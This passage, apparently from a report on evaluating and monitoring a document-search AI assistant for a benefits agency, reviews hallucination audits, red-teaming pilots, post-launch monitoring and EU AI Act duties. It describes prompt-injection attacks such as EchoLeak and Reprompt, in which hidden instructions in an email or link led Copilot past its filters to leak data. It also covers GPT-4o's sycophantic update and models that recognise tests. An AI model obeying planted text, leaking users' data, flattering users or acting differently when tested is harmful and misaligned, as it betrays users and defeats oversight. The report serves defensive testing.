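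Agreement with a mistaken user contributed to at most 6% of any product's hallucinations. Most errors came in response to questions that contained no trick, so a red team that asked only trick questions would have missed them.

The products show users which documents the search found, so the researchers could compare these with the answers to look for causes of the hallucinations. With Lexis+ AI, a failure to find the best sources contributed to 47% of the hallucinations. With Westlaw, the figure was 20%, and errors of reasoning contributed to 61%, often even when the search had found relevant documents. Better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw. These causes are only likely, because the researchers could not see which passages from the documents reached the model.

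They also noticed that Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the product removes citations to cases marked as bad law but leaves the sentences that relied on them. If so, the safeguard makes the error harder to catch, since the citation would have shown a lawyer that something was wrong. The agency could have the same problem if its assistant hid withdrawn circulars from the list of sources but still used them in its answers.

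Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and only the companies know what their customers usually ask, so the percentages don't estimate how often lawyers receive wrong answers in daily work. But the study set out to check whether document search had solved the problem, and its evidence on that is strong. Someone who hadn't taken part in the original marking re-marked 48 answers and agreed with 85% of the verdicts, so marking errors can't plausibly explain rates this high.

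The results are less useful to someone buying one of these products now, because the researchers collected all the answers between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis released a second generation of its product soon afterwards. The 2025 journal article and LLRX's *Hallucinations” by West &amp; Lexis AI?* (April 2026), which looks back at the study, both report the same round of tests. Rerunning the published questions would be a weak retest, because the researchers had to type them into the companies' own websites, and a company can correct the specific errors a study exposes without solving the general problem.

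### Chatbots and false news

A search-connected chatbot uses the web as its corpus, so anyone who can publish a page can try to influence it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard said the network was "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with false stories for them to pick up.

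A second audit found a far lower rate. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim.

The choice of questions can produce a gap of this size. Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 40% of its answers about obscure claims, which no reputable outlet has covered, and in 2% of its answers about well-known ones. Two auditors could both measure this chatbot correctly and still report rates of 33% and 5%, if obscure claims made up 82% of the first auditor's questions and 8% of the second's.

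Alyukov and colleagues' data show this effect in the sources that the chatbots cited. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard's report, five closely matched very specific Pravda stories, and three concerned claims that major media had widely debunked. Of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites, 14 were to NewsGuard's questions, 20 were to the specific ones, and none were to those about widely debunked claims. One of NewsGuard's questions, whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, also drew no links to Pravda, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025).

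But the mix of obscure and well-known questions can't fully explain the gap, because ten of the 13 questions in the second audit were NewsGuard's or narrow ones like them. The five from NewsGuard account for 160 of the answers. Even if all 21 failures had come from those 160, the rate would be 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33%. NewsGuard also tested ten chatbots rather than four, and may have used harder questions than the five that the researchers borrowed. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard also counted as failures some answers in which the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions or its marking rules, so outsiders can't work out how much each difference contributed.

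The 5% failure rate is also less precise than it would be with 416 independent answers. Three of the chatbots changed their verdict on only 3% to 4% of repeated questions, so most repeats added little information, as with the agency's 25 variants of one letter. Gemini changed its verdict on 17%. It also failed 13.5% of the time in both cities and produced two-thirds of all the failures, so the average over the four chatbots is of little use to someone choosing between them.

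A chatbot can also reject a claim and still link to the site that spreads it. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, only four used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one plainly identified it as a source of disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the more likely cause is a data void, a topic on which reputable sources have written little or nothing, rather than successful grooming. Their evidence fits this, but the two explanations are compatible because a propagandist has the best chance of being quoted on a subject nobody else covers. The researchers acknowledge that people can create voids deliberately, and Lawfare describes how a false story can fill one after spreading across fringe sites. In the laboratory, too, planted documents were easier to retrieve when few genuine ones closely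 matched the question. The agency could reduce this risk by writing clear guidance on subjects that only one old note covers, whether or not anyone is trying to exploit them.

### One application, three kinds of test

In both of these audits, the auditors wrote the questions. ARIA, a pilot by the US standards institute NIST, compared scripted questions, attacks and ordinary use. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) explain that five organisations submitted seven applications, each for one or more of three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. The tasks are harmless stand-ins for serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represents private or dangerous information that an assistant should withhold.

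Every application went through three kinds of test. In model testing, an engineer ran a script of three to eight prompts. Red-teamers tried to make the application break its rules, either by revealing something forbidden or by withholding something permitted. Field testers used it normally, for instance to plan their own trip. Annotators then read the conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

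*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) converts the results for three of the applications into risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst. The scores draw on the work of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. Each application had a different task, so the scores can be compared only within a row.

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
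| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The kind of test that gave the worst score differed each time. The trip planner did almost perfectly on its five scripted prompts, and annotators found no out-of-date information in those answers. They did find some when red-teamers (3.18) and ordinary users (2.81) asked their own questions. A team that ran only the scripted prompts would have had no reason to check how current the planner's information was.

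Ordinary use of the TV guide revealed a problem that scripted testing had not. Annotators gave its scripted answers the best possible score for quality, but field testers found it only moderately helpful, complete and satisfying. The field testers reported practically no spoilers, while annotators who read the same conversations gave a score of 3.26 for broken rules. The difference may partly reflect answers that withheld permitted information, which the questionnaire didn't cover. But somebody who hasn't seen a series may also not recognise a spoiler, just as a caseworker who doesn't know the four-week limit won't notice that "twelve weeks" is wrong. User complaints are therefore a poor way to find this kind of error.

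For the meal planner the pattern was reversed, and the script produced by far the worst score. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: users may have overlooked faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble what people really ask. The pilot doesn't show which explanation is right. The high score rests on eight prompts, most of them about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and it became the application's overall score because the method takes the worst of the three scores.

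Some of the finer scores seem too crude to use. For example, annotators' score for superfluous content in the red-team conversations was 4.69 for all three applications, so it can't distinguish them. Calibrating the annotators may also matter a great deal. In tables from Amironesei and colleagues, annotators found a broken rule in 29% of their definite verdicts before calibration and 18% after, although the two sets may cover different conversations. Greenberg and colleagues say that the scores shouldn't be used to rank models, partly because they don't yet include any measure of uncertainty.

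ARIA's method is more useful to the agency than its scores. The agency could give ten caseworkers invented claims to process with the assistant, then have an expert in housing support read the conversations. It would still need separate tests with hostile letters, because ARIA instructed red-teamers to attack through the chat and did not mention planting documents.

### Live applications in Singapore

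Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, came closer to the agency's position. It paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed an application with 16 specialist testing firms. Almost all the applications were already in use, and 13 of them answered from retrieved documents. The organisers, AI Verify Foundation (2025), published a detailed account of how the firms worked but chose not to ask for the test results. The account therefore shows what testers looked for and what difficulties they met, but not how often the applications failed.

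PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI both tested AskMax, the assistant that answers passengers' questions about check-in, shops and transport at Changi airport. According to an AI Verify Foundation case study, PRISM Eval used an automated tool to make thousands of hostile attempts to draw out unsafe content. Guardrails AI invented various kinds of passenger and generated realistic questions for each, looking for made-up answers, toxic content and needless refusals. An attack tool like PRISM Eval's is not designed to detect when the assistant refuses a harmless question about a connecting flight, while realistic passengers rarely try anything as devious as an attacker would. Without access to the results, outsiders cannot check how much the two sets of findings overlapped.

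An assistant at Changi General Hospital summarises medical reports and recommends when a patient should return for a check. The testing firm, Softserve, compared the final recommendations with a doctor's. It also checked the facts the model had extracted and ran them through the decision tree in the medical guideline. These extra checks can show whether a wrong recommendation began with a misread report or with a bad inference from correct facts. They can also catch a recommendation that is right only by chance.

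Other firms struggled to define what counted as a failure. According to AI Verify Foundation, Knovel tested an assistant for the Singapore government agency HTX and found that the model often drew conclusions instead of quoting its sources, and that useful inferences were hard to tell from inventions. According to the main report, "faithfulness" can mean either that the documents support an answer or only that they don't contradict it. For example, if no document covers how many hours a student may work, the answer "twelve a week" meets only the second definition.

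Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, and most firms ran only a few hundred cases. A guest article in the report, by a co-founder of Guardrails AI, also makes a mistake that could mislead a buyer. It says that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

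Most organisations worried about inaccurate answers, and few prioritised security or preventing the disclosure of private data, perhaps because 12 of the 17 applications served only their own staff. The agency's assistant also serves only staff, but people outside the agency write part of its corpus. The pilot has since become a permanent programme, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The later cases in AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2025) include LawNet AI, a legal search tool from the Singapore Academy of Law, so outside testing of legal assistants has continued, at least in Singapore.

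### Flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products

Audits like these mostly measure how often an assistant gives poor answers. Evidence that an outsider can use a deployed assistant to steal data comes from vulnerability reports, several of which concern Microsoft's Copilot products.

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security published EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their emails, chats and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot to pass confidential material out of the company when it retrieved the email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions, its filter for outside links, and a browser policy that limited where the page could load content from. It could expose anything Copilot could read on that employee's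 behalf. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said the flaw had affected no customers.

Reprompt, an attack that the security firm Varonis published in January 2026, affected the consumer version, Copilot Personal. The victim had to click once on a link to Microsoft's site, which started a request in the victim's signed-in session. Copilot had a safeguard against sending data out, but it covered only the opening request. An attacker could have obtained personal details from the victim's files and past conversations. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published it, and nobody had reported attacks that used it. Business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot weren't exposed.

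In both cases, the leak arose from a combination of parts that each worked more or less as intended. The model followed text in its input, the web page loaded or opened a URL that Microsoft trusted, and the permission system let the assistant read what its user was entitled to read. The agency's permission filter could likewise pass every test and still not prevent such a leak. For example, a caseworker in the North district may properly read a protected address in a North case file. If a hostile letter causes the assistant to send that address to an outside server, the address leaks even though no unauthorised person has queried the index.

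The agency therefore has to test the whole path, from the upload portal to the page on the caseworker's screen. The fictitious addresses that Zhou recommends would help, provided that testers look for them in the browser's outgoing traffic as well as in the assistant's replies. Simply preventing the page from loading anything from outside the agency may help more than a better classifier, because it stops data from leaving that way however persuasive the letter is.

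Fixing one route of attack leaves others open. EchoLeak began with an email and Reprompt with a link, so a better email filter would not have stopped Reprompt. The two flaws were also in different products, so Reprompt isn't evidence that Microsoft repaired EchoLeak badly. Two more reports about Copilot products followed in 2026, SearchLeak in June and CoSnitch in August.

### What a list of reported flaws can't show

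The count of four named flaws in 14 months is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into looking for them. Researchers publish the attack that worked and seldom mention the ones that failed. Suppose researchers spend 2,000 working days on one assistant and find four serious flaws, and spend 20 days on a rival and find none. Even if flaws were equally easy to find in both, at one per 500 days, the 20-day search would have a 96% chance of finding none.

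Copilot attracts attention because many companies use it and it can read much of their data, so the reports can't show whether it is less secure than a product few people have studied. They may count slightly in its favour, since Microsoft has repaired flaws that a less-studied product might still contain. A small supplier that tells the agency it has never had a reported vulnerability should also say who has looked for one.

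Public reports undercount the vulnerabilities that red-teamers find, because some results are never published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes another exercise in the ARIA programme, in which about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in October 2024 and found 139 new ways to break them. NIST never published the results, reportedly because of political pressure.

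The absence of known attacks is also limited evidence that none occurred. EchoLeak and Reprompt each went unrepaired for several months after the first private report, and someone else could have found the same flaw in that time. Microsoft can search its records for signs of an attack, but outsiders can't. A leak that looks like an ordinary question followed by an ordinary page load may also leave little trace, depending on what the operator records.

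A vulnerability report proves that a particular failure is possible, so the agency can use each new report as a test case. It can ask its supplier whether the agency's assistant has the same combination of document, page and permissions, then try to reproduce the failure on the staging copy.

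## What changes after launch, and what monitoring can show

A reported flaw that the agency can't reproduce on its staging copy in November may still be exploitable in February, because the assistant will have changed by then. The agency makes some of these changes, its supplier makes others, and some happen without anyone deciding on them.

### Five changes at the agency

Documents change most often. Suppose that in January a new law raises the limit on time abroad from four weeks to six. The agency adds a circular with the new limit but leaves the old guidance in the index, so the search returns two official documents that disagree. The November tests didn't cover that conflict, and the regression test that expects "four weeks" now passes when the assistant gives the outdated limit.

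The same month, one fraud team takes over both the North and South districts, and an administrator gives its investigators access to both sets of files. In November, no North account could retrieve a South file, but that result doesn't apply to the investigators' accounts. A hostile letter in a South file can now mislead people working on either district.

In February, the supplier replaces the language model. The agency's engineers had kept the planted twelve-week letter from affecting the assistant's answers by labelling each passage with its source, but those labels may have less effect on the new model.

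Engineers then connect a tool that emails applicants. In November, a wrong limit could only appear on a caseworker's screen, where someone might notice it. Now the assistant can email it directly to a tenant. The tool also creates a new way for an address to leak if the assistant follows instructions in a hostile letter.

Caseworkers have started pasting whole letters into the question box and asking what to do. A pasted letter bypasses the search and its filters and reaches the model as part of the user's message. The November testers uploaded all their letters through the portal, so their results don't cover this route.

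### Test prompts and real questions

People's questions may differ from the test prompts as soon as the assistant launches. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity by comparing sentence embeddings and by using TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to distinctive ones.

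| Average similarity | By words (TF-IDF) | By sentence embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. Some of that gap is to be expected, because real queries cover so many subjects that two picked at random would also have little in common. On two other measures, the benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries, which doesn't fit well with Kaur's description of them as partly redundant. Still, the comparison is good evidence that neither benchmark represents ordinary use.

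As Kaur acknowledges, the difference between an attack benchmark and ordinary questions does not show whether the benchmark resembles real attacks. Its designers want it to differ from ordinary questions, and it could still closely resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

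A test that finds no failures on one mix of inputs places no upper bound on the failure rate for another mix, unless the tester adds an assumption that links the two. Suppose all 300 of the agency's test letters were typed, and the assistant mishandles every photographed letter but no others. The test finds no failures, but if 60% of later uploads are photographs, the failure rate is 60%.

One such assumption is that no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as it was in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the rate on the test mix:

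failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in the test mix

If c is 5, the agency's upper bound of 1% becomes 5%. The agency could check this assumption for ordinary letters by counting formats, lengths and subjects. It can't rely on the assumption for attackers who adapt, because they will send whatever works, however rare it was in the test.

### When a model update changes behaviour

Newer models are often better overall, but an update can make a particular behaviour worse. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) ran the same 726 hostile prompts on four models and then on their successors. The attack success rate rose from 4–7% for GPT-4o to 26–27% for GPT-5, and from below 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19–20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate fell for Mistral's Pixtral models.

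The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. The paper's summary gives increases of only 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, which don't match its own rates for each model. Different groups of people also marked the two rounds. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often, so an agency that relied on refusals would have lost some protection but gained more useful answers.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but 22.9% of cases got worse. Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't state. If the agency's assistant names the circular behind each answer without being told to, the agency should add that requirement to the prompt. It can't state every requirement, because models followed stated requirements less well as the prompts grew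 longer.

The agency also cannot save money by rerunning only the cases most likely to fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) concludes that no single warning sign works across updates. The agency should therefore rerun the whole suite.

Requesting a dated release of a model helps, but other things that affect the replies can still change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its models. One began on August 5, 2025, and initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised that share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Engineers corrected the routing on September 4. The company's evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

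*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause, but ordinary variation between replies could also explain a single failure.

A small change to the product around a model can also affect performance. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the prompt of its coding assistant, Claude Code, to make answers shorter. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. Broader testing later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after release. It now runs a broad suite of evaluations for every change to that prompt.

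Even a trial with real users can miss a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the prepared evaluations looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

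### Models that recognise a test

A test can miss something about the system or its use, but a model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading developers scored highest in its family.

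*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it studied also distinguished test prompts from real ones. Neither result shows that models act on the difference. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked, and they assumed that the models answered honestly. But they cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognition changed the models' safety-related behaviour, which suggests that recognising a test could affect how a model behaves.

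When a question looks like a test, a model might behave well because test answers are marked, or carelessly because they have no real consequences. The agency can reduce the obvious signs of a test by giving invented claims realistic names, dates and clutter, and by asking questions the way caseworkers do. It should also compare the test results with a sample of answers from daily work.

### Evaluations built from real conversations

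Models find tests harder to recognise when they are built from real users' questions, because most of those questions weren't written as tests. When Williams and colleagues replayed past ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replays as evaluations, close to the 5.4% of real traffic it classified that way. It recognised 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests, often from cues such as exam-style questions.

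The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with seven for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Often, however, the rates changed little, and for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the replays.

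Rates also changed while a model was in use. The typical variation during one model's use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may account for some of that variation. A failure rate the agency measures in November may therefore be a poor estimate for January, even if the supplier has changed nothing.

The agency could use the same method by replaying recent caseworker questions on a new version before release. It would need to use current documents and each caseworker's permissions, and to disconnect the tools so that the replay didn't alter real files. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files, so their results provide little evidence of how well the method detects hostile letters.

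Replays are also poor at detecting rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. An agency that receives 2,000 questions each working day would need 100 working days, or about five months, to collect 200,000. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to red-teaming, which remains necessary for failures that ordinary conversations don't trigger.

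### Six ways to watch the live assistant

After launch, the agency can look for failures that have already happened. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three NIST workshops and 87 papers and found no settled set of methods. The obstacles they list include a lack of correct answers to compare against, logs scattered across systems, and the conflict between detail and privacy. The six methods below miss different things.

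| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled logs | Common errors, including ones nobody expected | Rare attacks, and falsehoods the reviewer doesn't recognise | High: reviewers read real case details |
| Automatic alerts | Known patterns, such as an unrequested tool call | New attacks and ordinary-looking wrong answers | Moderate to high: software scans everything, and people read what it flags |
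| Harmless planted test documents | Broken filters, permissions or alerts along the tested route | Other routes and differently worded attacks | Low, if the claims and accounts are invented |
| User reports | Visible faults and sudden declines in quality | Errors that users believe | Moderate: a report may include a claimant's details |
| Bounties for outside testers | New attacks and unexpected combinations of flaws | Whatever nobody looks for, and faults absent from the copy they test | Low on a copy with invented files, high on the live system |
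| Scheduled retests | Old faults that have returned | Faults the suite doesn't cover | Low with invented cases, higher with replayed questions |

Suppose one hostile letter affects three of the 40,000 answers an assistant gives in a month. Reviewers who read 1,000 answers chosen at random have about a 7% chance of seeing any of them.

The agency can focus some of the reading on conversations that went badly. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour. This won't catch false answers that satisfy the caseworker. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* similarly reports that hidden instructions can distort a summary that still looks reliable.

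User reports helped Anthropic find both sets of faults described above, so users should have an easy way to report problems, and someone should read what they send. Ratings are less trustworthy. OpenAI, which had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for its failed GPT-4o update, says they can favour agreeable answers. Participants in NIST's workshops also warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

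Planted test documents can show whether the other methods work. Kaur recommends testing red-teamers on a system with a known weakness, and the agency can test its monitoring the same way. Suppose it adds 20 known failures from invented claims to the reviewers' queue and they notice 14. A month without a finding is then stronger evidence that failures are rare than it would be if they had noticed two. The planted text has to be harmless even if a filter fails, for example a rule about a benefit that doesn't exist.

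Privacy limits what the agency can learn from monitoring. Anthropic's controls restricted its engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the faults of 2025 harder to reproduce. A full log at the agency would duplicate its most sensitive files. The agency could store document identifiers instead of passages and keep full text only for flagged answers, but an investigator might then find that the document no longer exists.

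All six methods could miss the false twelve-week limit, because the caseworker believes it, the regression suite doesn't include the letter, and the answer looks normal. The agency would have a better chance of catching it with an alert that flags any answer that states a general rule and cites only an uploaded letter.

### A rule for when to retest

Monitoring can't replace testing when the system changes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a lasting regression set and a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. The agency could adapt this rule as follows.

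| Change | Results that no longer hold | Tests required |
|---|---|---|
| Daily uploads | How often the search finds a planted letter, as the corpus grows | Regression suite every night; new hostile letters every month |
| Guidance replaced or withdrawn | Every result on that subject | Correct the expected answers, then repeat all questions on the subject and check that the old text is gone |
| Permissions | Leak tests for the affected accounts | The same questions from accounts with and without access, again after the index synchronises |
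| Search settings or embedding model | Retrieval rates and passage coverage | Retrieval tests, then the whole suite |
| Language model, prompt or filters | Results that depend on the replies or on what the filters block | Whole suite with harmless controls, replayed questions, a new adaptive campaign and a check of the judge's error rates |
| New tool | The threat model and severity ratings | A new threat model, attacks aimed at each new action and a check of outgoing traffic |
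| Different questions from users | Average failure rates | A fresh sample of recent questions, including any new way of supplying documents |

The agency can follow this rule only if it knows about each change. Under the UK's code of practice, developers should log changes to prompts and configurations, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). The agency's contract with its supplier should also require notice of model changes. To detect unannounced changes, the agency can ask the assistant a small set of fixed questions several times a day.

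*RADE* also defines a simple measure of change between versions t and t + 1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives for request x, such as answering, declining or taking an action. Suppose the outcome changes in 30 of 400 test cases after an update, so D is 7.5%. Because replies can vary between runs of the same version, the agency should first run the old version twice. If those two runs differ in eight cases, or 2%, the update has probably changed something, and someone should read the 30 cases, some of which may be improvements.

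D can be zero even if the assistant has switched from "four weeks" to "twelve weeks", because both count as answering. *RADE* therefore also checks whether the answers are correct. A single total can also hide a change that affects only a few kinds of behaviour, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one that an overall score would have missed. The agency should therefore calculate D separately for leaks, refusals, tool use and every other kind of failure.

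### What continuous testing can solve

A nightly test seems to solve the problem of outdated results, but how much it helps depends on what it can detect. Suppose a fault appears at a random moment, tests run every T days, and each test independently detects the fault with probability s. The average delay before detection is

T × (1/s − 1/2)

If each test tries the planted letter once, s is 0.35, because the letter succeeded in 7 of 20 sessions. A nightly test would take 2.4 days on average to detect the fault, and a test every 30 days would take 71 days. If s is 1%, even a nightly test would take over three months on average. If the suite doesn't cover the fault, s is zero and running it more often doesn't help. Anthropic already ran regular evaluations in 2025, yet the routing fault lasted a month. The company responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously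 on its live systems.

The agency can test a new model, prompt or tool before release and give it to a few caseworkers first, so that most caseworkers never use an untested version. Some changes it controls can't wait for testing, such as withdrawing a former employee's access, and the agency has to test those immediately afterwards. It can't prevent changes in what users ask or what attackers try, so for those changes continuous testing only shortens the period in which a result is out of date. Rao and colleagues list the best frequency for monitoring as an open question.

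The agency can also limit what each change can affect. If the search returns an uploaded letter only for questions about the claim it belongs to, new letters can't alter answers about other claims. The nightly tests would then mainly have to check that this restriction still works, which is much easier than anticipating what the letters will say.

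## What regulatory documentation asks for and what test results let it say

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires technical documentation for every high-risk system. An agency in the EU may therefore have to describe both the restrictions on what a system's search returns and the results of its tests. The restrictions are easy to document because an engineer can point to the setting, but it is harder to describe test results without claiming too much.

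### Rules about a benefit and decisions about a person

AI can be high-risk under the Act if it is in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or is intended for a use listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists the annex's eight areas, including essential public and private services. In that area, the annex covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The Act's preamble names housing assistance among these benefits.

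An assistant that tells a caseworker how long someone on housing support can stay abroad is only looking up a rule, but it is helping to assess a person if the caseworker asks whether a particular tenant has lost her entitlement after five weeks in Lisbon. The same model and index can answer both questions, so the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, which summarises draft guidelines that the European Commission published in 2026, human involvement doesn't affect the classification. The agency therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by pointing out that a caseworker takes the final decision. It also can't avoid them by having one system extract travel dates from letters and another apply the four-week limit, because the draft treats linked systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about an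 individual.

Summaries of an applicant's papers are a borderline case. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only prepare for an assessment, and the agency might argue that a summary is preparation. That argument is weak if caseworkers read the summary instead of the papers, because a summary that doesn't mention a missing payslip can then determine the outcome of the claim. The exemption never applies to profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's finances. An assistant that reads bank statements and suggests whether the applicant's income is low enough to qualify is probably profiling.

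A narrow statement of purpose helps only if the agency keeps to it. If the agency writes "answers questions about guidance" and then uses the assistant to assess individual claims, it has changed the purpose and takes on the duties that come with the new one. The agency's assistant already searches case files, so it is safer to assume that it is high-risk.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason.

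A system already in service on the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing changes. An agency's assistant launched in 2026 could therefore run for almost four years without a complete file if the agency made no significant changes to its design from December 2027. An agency that replaced its model and connected an email tool in one winter is unlikely to go that long without such a change.

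### What the provider has to test and sign

The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. Under Article 9, it must test a high-risk system before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. The Act gives no figures. Suppose the agency sets a threshold of 1% for the 95% upper bound on the success rate of hostile letters. Its 300 letters from 12 templates would not meet that threshold, because the bound is 2.0% after adjusting for the similarity of the variants. If the agency could choose its threshold after the test, it could choose 2%. Another 300 letters with no failures would lower the bound to about 1.4% if they were variants of the same templates, or to about 1.0% if they came from 12 new templates.

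Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities clear information for checking it. Annex IV lists what the file must contain, including software versions, testing procedures, metrics, cybersecurity measures, test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Records like the one for letter 22 would make up most of the log. The head of testing could sign a statement that 300 letters did not mislead a particular version, but no test would justify a signed statement that the assistant is secure.

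Article 13 requires instructions for users. These must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could affect those levels. An expected level is a prediction about letters that nobody has written yet, so the provider needs a reason besides the test results to believe that it will be close to the tested level.

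Providers of benefits systems assess their own compliance. No outside body has to read the documentation before launch, though a national authority can demand it later. An overstatement in it may therefore go unchallenged until something goes wrong.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must have a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan. The provider must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

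A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The agency can plan for daily uploads, replaced circulars and new model releases by describing them in the file, along with the retests each requires. Connecting a tool that emails applicants may well be a substantial modification if the agency never planned for it. Letting the assistant recommend whose payments to stop would change its purpose.

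Test results can become outdated long before the law requires a new assessment. If the agency planned for a new model release, installing it may not count as a substantial modification, even though the old model's results don't show how the new one behaves.

### Two legal terms for one technical idea

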